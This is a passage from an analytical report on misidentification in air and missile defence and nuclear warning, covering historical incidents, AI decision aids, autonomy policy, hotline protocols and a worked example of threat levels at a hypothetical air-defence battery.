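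People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant mentioned blindly following the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is mild reassurance at best, since people may not notice or admit how much the advice influenced them. Someone who distrusts a computer's morals can also still trust it to identify a track as a missile.

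### How AI could reduce errors

The best argument for learned systems is that people and hand-written rules have already made serious identification errors. A good classifier could combine height, speed, route, radio replies and flight schedules to reduce both kinds of error, as the better sensor did in the worked example. On the Vincennes, a prominent message that the aircraft was climbing inside an air corridor would have contradicted the shouted reports of a dive.

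Recognising airliners is a promising use for classifiers because vast numbers of airliner recordings exist. It should therefore be easier to train a classifier to recognise an ordinary departure than the opening of a war, for which there are hardly any examples. Unlike the crew, a classifier does not get tired or frightened. But if the threat level is one of its inputs, the crew's expectation of an attack can still influence its output.

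AI could also give people more time. The American military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq invasion targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. An air-defence headquarters could use the time saved to find out whether a suspicious track is a late departure or a damaged friendly aircraft.

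In the war with Iran, the United States used the speed of AI analysis largely to attack thousands of targets in a short time. Faster analysis gives commanders more time to think only if they choose to use it that way, which is harder if the enemy has sped up too. The case for AI is strongest in defence against aircraft, where a few extra minutes can settle an identification. It is weaker against ballistic missiles, because even a perfect display can't delay a missile's arrival.

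### Rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear use

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. This rule addresses the misunderstanding behind the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

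Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may target only equipment, not people. A Patriot-like battery that fires automatically at missiles unless someone stops it would seem to qualify.

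The exemption from senior review depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a system meant for use against missiles would still qualify even if it sometimes mistook an aircraft for one. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment. Navies and armies have used such defences for decades and know them well. That is a better reason for the exemption than a lack of time in battle, since the review takes place long before any battle. But it is a weaker reason when an old defence contains a new learned classifier. For weapons that need senior review, a substantial change to the algorithm can require a new review.

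The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only estimates the threat level would probably fall outside it, even if its estimate led a commander to declare weapons free. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which might close this gap.

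On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when the website Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", but not an overhaul. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the exemption for local defence has changed.

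NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Many people saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. The memorandum places responsibility for the use of AI within the military chain of command. This avoids the risk of a supplier's restriction blocking a defensive system during an attack, but it also removes one outside check on what commanders ask a model to do.

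International commitments are broader and looser. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, leaving out Israel and North Korea. Under this promise, models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders receive. If a president personally ordered a launch because a model had wrongly reported an attack, the decision would still count as human-controlled.

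## Ways to limit authority that widens with the threat

Keeping a person in charge of a decision does little good if that person sees only the machine's output. After the American warning failures of 1980, the Vincennes shootdown and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, investigators tried to give crews something to check that output against and to limit what a wrong output could set off. Nearly every such safeguard uses up time or readiness that a force under real attack may not be able to spare.

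### Missile warning after June 1980

The simplest change was at SAC, where the duty officer had been alerting the bombers on any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that a new interim instruction required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with data SAC received directly from the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further on 12 and 27 June 1980, ordering that nobody raise the force posture or move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

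SAC already had both sets of data, so comparing them would take very little time. On 3 June, the comparison would have kept the bomber crews in their barracks and the Pacific command post on the ground. But it mainly catches faults that arise after the sensors have collected their data. Of the four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, two followed computer or communications faults. In the other two, the sensors had detected real objects (a falling rocket body and Soviet training missiles), so requiring sensor data would have been a much weaker safeguard.

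The rule could also delay the response to a real attack. SAC received data directly only from the satellites and the coastal PAVE PAWS radars. If the satellites had failed, it would have learned of missiles coming over the Arctic or from the Gulf of Mexico only through NORAD, and would have had no data of its own to compare with NORAD's. The phrase "under most conditions" presumably allowed for exceptions in such cases.

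NORAD also changed its filler message to report only the state of the communications system. The message no longer gave numbers of missiles, so a stray digit could not turn it into a warning. Monitors set off an alarm in NORAD's command post whenever a real warning message went out, and a new display showed its officers what the other command posts were receiving.

Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if a digit has changed on the way, the two results will almost certainly differ. This works only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part. The suspect chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, so a check added after that stage would have accepted the false numbers as correct. NORAD's new programs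 covered this gap by tracing each message through every stage of its preparation.

The Air Force set up a separate test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain to prevent a repeat of November 1979, when test data reached the live screens. The centre began work on 29 September 1980. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months had taken less than two months, because senior officials now considered the need urgent.

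According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. The Joint Chiefs wanted this result, but it is only modest evidence that their order worked, because most earlier faults don't seem to have caused any forces to move either. NORAD staff thought their equipment had already been producing false data two or three times a year.

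The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* attributes the lack of losses from false alarms mostly to very conservative engineering. The replacement for the old filler message was conservative, unlike the original, because it removed a way for the system to fail without adding a part that could break.

### Displays and warnings after the Vincennes

Many of the proposals after the Vincennes shootdown were about how information reached the captain. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large displays, and to find a way to make the IFF query device follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. A device that followed the airliner would probably not have picked up the stray military reply from the runway. Admiral Crowe suggested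 displaying "ascending" or "descending" and separating the vital data from the rest.

Crowe also wanted crews to have a formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners fly. A senior officer should confirm or reject important reports, especially those that change the crew's assessment just as the captain is about to fire. If that took five seconds, Flight 655 would have come about half a mile closer. The delay adds little risk when the officer can read the correct altitude on their own console, but it adds more against a fast missile that appears at short range.

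Fogarty proposed that the fleet agree on a matrix for telling airliners from attackers. He also proposed that live missile exercises include drones that would fly like airliners and use civil codes near simulated attackers. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

General Crist rejected two of Fogarty's proposals. The first was to tell Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist preferred to work through the international civil aviation organisation. The second was a radio warning that gave the aircraft's code, position, altitude, course and speed, so that its pilot would know the message was for him. Crist thought the existing warning was adequate. Fogarty's wording seems better, because an airliner's pilot has no reason to answer a call to an "Iranian F-14".

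Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the rest in August 1988, but his approval committed the Navy only to reassessing the design of the displays. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write that the Vincennes and Stark incidents together led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme therefore had to address both a mistaken shot and a missed attack. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe a prototype display that helped officers find explanations for the evidence in front of them. In their baseline tests, set in tense coastal waters, existing displays still did not serve experienced officers well.

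Similar problems occurred on the Gettysburg in 2024. The crew trusted an IFF set that wasn't working, and the captain fired even though the friendly jets had been correctly identified.

### Patriot after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, linking Patriot to other air-defence systems and giving its operators more control. Corridors need little new equipment, but an enemy who learns where they are can use them too. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, so more operator control could let more missiles through.

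Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, was slow to arrive. In its report for 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, said the services were still installing software to share Mode 5 identifications over Link 16 and still planning to improve how Patriot and Aegis query an aircraft before firing. Testers had earlier worried that an enemy could fake the basic Mode 5 reply, in which case a protection against fratricide would cause defenders to miss attacks.

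The Army developed new Patriot software and tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. According to Hawley, this larger team might take over the decision to fire from "two people inside a van". When the Army tested both changes a few years after the war, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent, as were lost tracks, mixed-up tracks and broken network links. The test crews had not met their training objectives, which made it hard to tell how much the new centre helped. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the current standard provided, but the request to release it largely left this unaddressed.

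A larger team may also need more time than it has. Hawley puts the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. A battalion headquarters might have found out within a minute that a Tornado was due home, but ten seconds would barely have been enough time to ask.

### General rules and what they cost

The evidence for raising the threat level should be independent of the evidence for firing at a particular track. Headquarters can help by sending its reasons along with the level. Hart and Goldwater favoured a similar separation between commands, with one judging whether an attack was under way and another responding to it. They found no disagreement with this idea but little or no formal study of it. Requiring independent evidence becomes risky when only one radar can see the attack, because waiting for a separate source may mean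 waiting for an explosion. A sensible compromise is to send crews to their consoles on a warning from a single source, but not to lower the standard for identifying a target.

Commanders should release reversible protective steps before irreversible ones. A step is safely reversible only if it leaves the other barriers in place. Readying the Patriot launchers in 2003 did not leave them in place, because the system was in automatic mode. Odom applied similar reasoning to nuclear missiles in a 1979 memo that the National Security Archive (2019) published. He argued against launching quickly on electronic warnings, which were "just not good enough". He also pointed out that the missiles would have hit "empty Soviet silos". Launching quickly would therefore have gained little. This argument is much weaker for air defence, where an interceptor fired too late is useless.

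Authority that lapses unless someone renews it limits how long a mistaken threat level can do harm, but busy staff may forget. Suppose headquarters misses one renewal in 50. If it has to renew the authority every six hours, a ten-day crisis involves 40 renewals and a 55% chance of at least one accidental lapse. With daily renewals the chance falls to 18%, but a mistaken level can then last a whole day. Reminding the crew before the authority expires would help, unless an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that has to renew it.

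Actions should also end when the alarm that caused them is withdrawn. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific command post took off within seven minutes and flew for about three and a half hours, even though the emergency launch had been called off. If every order named the alarm behind it, withdrawing the alarm could cancel the order unless a commander gave a new reason. The all-clear could be false, however. SAC guarded against this that night by keeping its bomber crews on board after they shut down their engines, so they could have restarted with little delay when warnings reappeared on its screen.

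A track should start with a neutral label such as "unknown", and only evidence about the object itself should change it to "hostile". Under weapons free, a crew may also fire at unknown tracks, so the label protects an aircraft only if the crew must also have some positive sign of an attack before firing. The drawback is that an attacker disguised as an airliner, the case that worried Crowe, gets closer before the crew fires.

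### Contact with the other side

Direct contact helps later in the chain, when an opponent has to decide what a shot or an alert means. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 and added two satellite circuits in 1971, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Another 1971 agreement covered notifications meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war. A 1976 protocol, included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, made these notifications faster. Both sides held the full texts of six messages in advance, so the sender had to transmit only a code word and a number.

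| Code | Situation | Information the receiver must send back |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation | Whatever it considers necessary |
| ATOM 222 | The sender's warning system has detected unidentified objects | What it has, urgently |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with the sender's warning system or its communications | What it has, urgently |
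| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent one of the sender's non-nuclear missiles beyond its territory | Whatever it considers necessary |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and might misread the receiver's actions | What it has, urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the receiver might misread the sender's actions | Whatever it considers necessary |

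The protocol took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

American officials thought they could send a short hotline message within five minutes, but translating an incoming Soviet one had usually taken about ten minutes. The codes save time on the first message, though not on a detailed answer. The alarm of November 1979 was over in less than six minutes, so an exchange of messages would have come too late to settle it. An alert that lasts for hours, like the one in 1973, leaves plenty of time for an exchange.

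None of the six messages clearly fits the failures of 1979 and 1980, when one side's computers gave false warnings and its forces moved in response. Five days after the November alarm, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been told about the warning. It would have been useful to have a seventh message saying that a false alarm had caused certain precautions and that they were ending.

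Contact can also make a missed attack more likely if leaders wait for an answer before protecting their forces. An attacker would deny attacking, so a bare denial is almost no evidence. Details that sensors can check, such as the launch site and planned path of a test missile, are much stronger evidence. An inquiry like ATOM 222 also reveals that the sender suspects an attack, which might lead the other side to raise its own alert.

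In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine arms-control messages as well as urgent ones. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the centres have proven their worth, but concede that their effect on risk is hard to measure. The centres kept a channel open when other contacts had become rare. Regular use also gives the staff practice and makes the arrival of a message less likely to cause alarm.

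### One battery at three threat levels

A hypothetical air-defence battery guarding a port near a civil airport shows how the rules work together. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second appears on its radar 60 kilometres away, and the battery must hit it before it comes within 10 kilometres. Interceptors fly at one kilometre a second, and the crew needs ten seconds to see whether the first has missed before firing a second. To leave time for both shots, the crew must fire the first within 165 seconds of detecting the aircraft. A low cruise missile at the same speed appears only 25 kilometres away, but the battery can hit it as close as 2 kilometres, which leaves 75 seconds to fire the first shot. A ballistic missile leaves about 40 seconds.

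Calling the aircraft by radio takes 30 seconds, asking the airport tower takes 30, and asking a neighbouring unit with a different kind of sensor takes 20. One operator could make all three checks on an aircraft with 85 seconds to spare. For a cruise missile, the crew asks only the neighbouring unit, and for a ballistic missile, a computer has to compare the sensors.

| | Quiet | Tense | Under attack |
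|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies the level | Normal conditions | Any credible warning | Explosions, or two kinds of sensor apart from the battery's own radar |
| Readiness | Two operators, one loaded launcher | Full crew, all launchers loaded | Full crew, all launchers loaded |
| Firing at aircraft | Sector headquarters approves | Sector headquarters approves | Battery commander decides after the three checks |
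| Firing at cruise missiles | Battery commander decides after asking the neighbouring unit | Same | Same |
| Firing at ballistic missiles | An operator approves | An operator approves | Automatic if two sensors agree |
| When the level lapses | Never | After 12 hours, to quiet | After 2 hours, to tense |

Every track starts as "unknown" at all three threat levels. Firing at an aircraft requires a positive sign of an attack, and loading a launcher never switches on automatic fire. If headquarters withdraws an alarm, the battery immediately drops from "under attack" to "tense", but its crew stays at the consoles.

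Suppose headquarters wrongly declares an attack, and an airliner with a dead transponder takes off. The tower identifies it and the battery crew holds fire. If the tower's line is busy, the commander may still fire only if the aircraft does something like dive at the port. The time limit also reduces the risk. If ten flights an hour pass the battery and one in 1,000 can't answer IFF, a mistaken threat level exposes 0.24 such flights on average if it lasts a day, and 0.02 if it lasts two hours. If the battery did hit a foreign aircraft by mistake, the government would need to tell the other side quickly, before they mistook the shot for the start of a larger attack.

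The same restraint could let through a bomber imitating an airliner. If one in 1,000 silent aircraft leaving the airport were such a bomber, firing at all of them would destroy 999 airliners for every bomber. With 150 people on each airliner, the bomber would have to be able to kill about 150,000 people to justify this on the death toll alone. If one in ten were a bomber, it would have to be able to kill 1,350. A headquarters that seriously expects such an attack should close the airport, because with few harmless aircraft left in the air, silence would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

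The time limit is most dangerous if an attack destroys the headquarters, because after two hours the battery would return to "tense" and nobody could approve firing at aircraft. One solution is to let a battery that has lost contact keep its wider authority for another two hours if its own crew has seen an explosion, since a broken telephone line wouldn't cause one. A crew that has seen nothing could still fire at missiles. An enemy could get around this rule by cutting the lines quietly and then sending piloted aircraft, but without the requirement to have seen an explosion, every long communications failure would leave the crew free to fire at aircraft on its own authority.

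A surprise attack on a quiet day would do the most damage. If ten cruise missiles arrive together and the one loaded launcher holds four interceptors, at least six missiles reach the port. The port gets hit mainly because the other launchers are empty, which weaker identification standards would not fix. The 20-second check matters less, since it leaves 55 of the 75 seconds. Loading the other launchers takes few resources and is easy to undo, so the battery should do it even on a weak warning.
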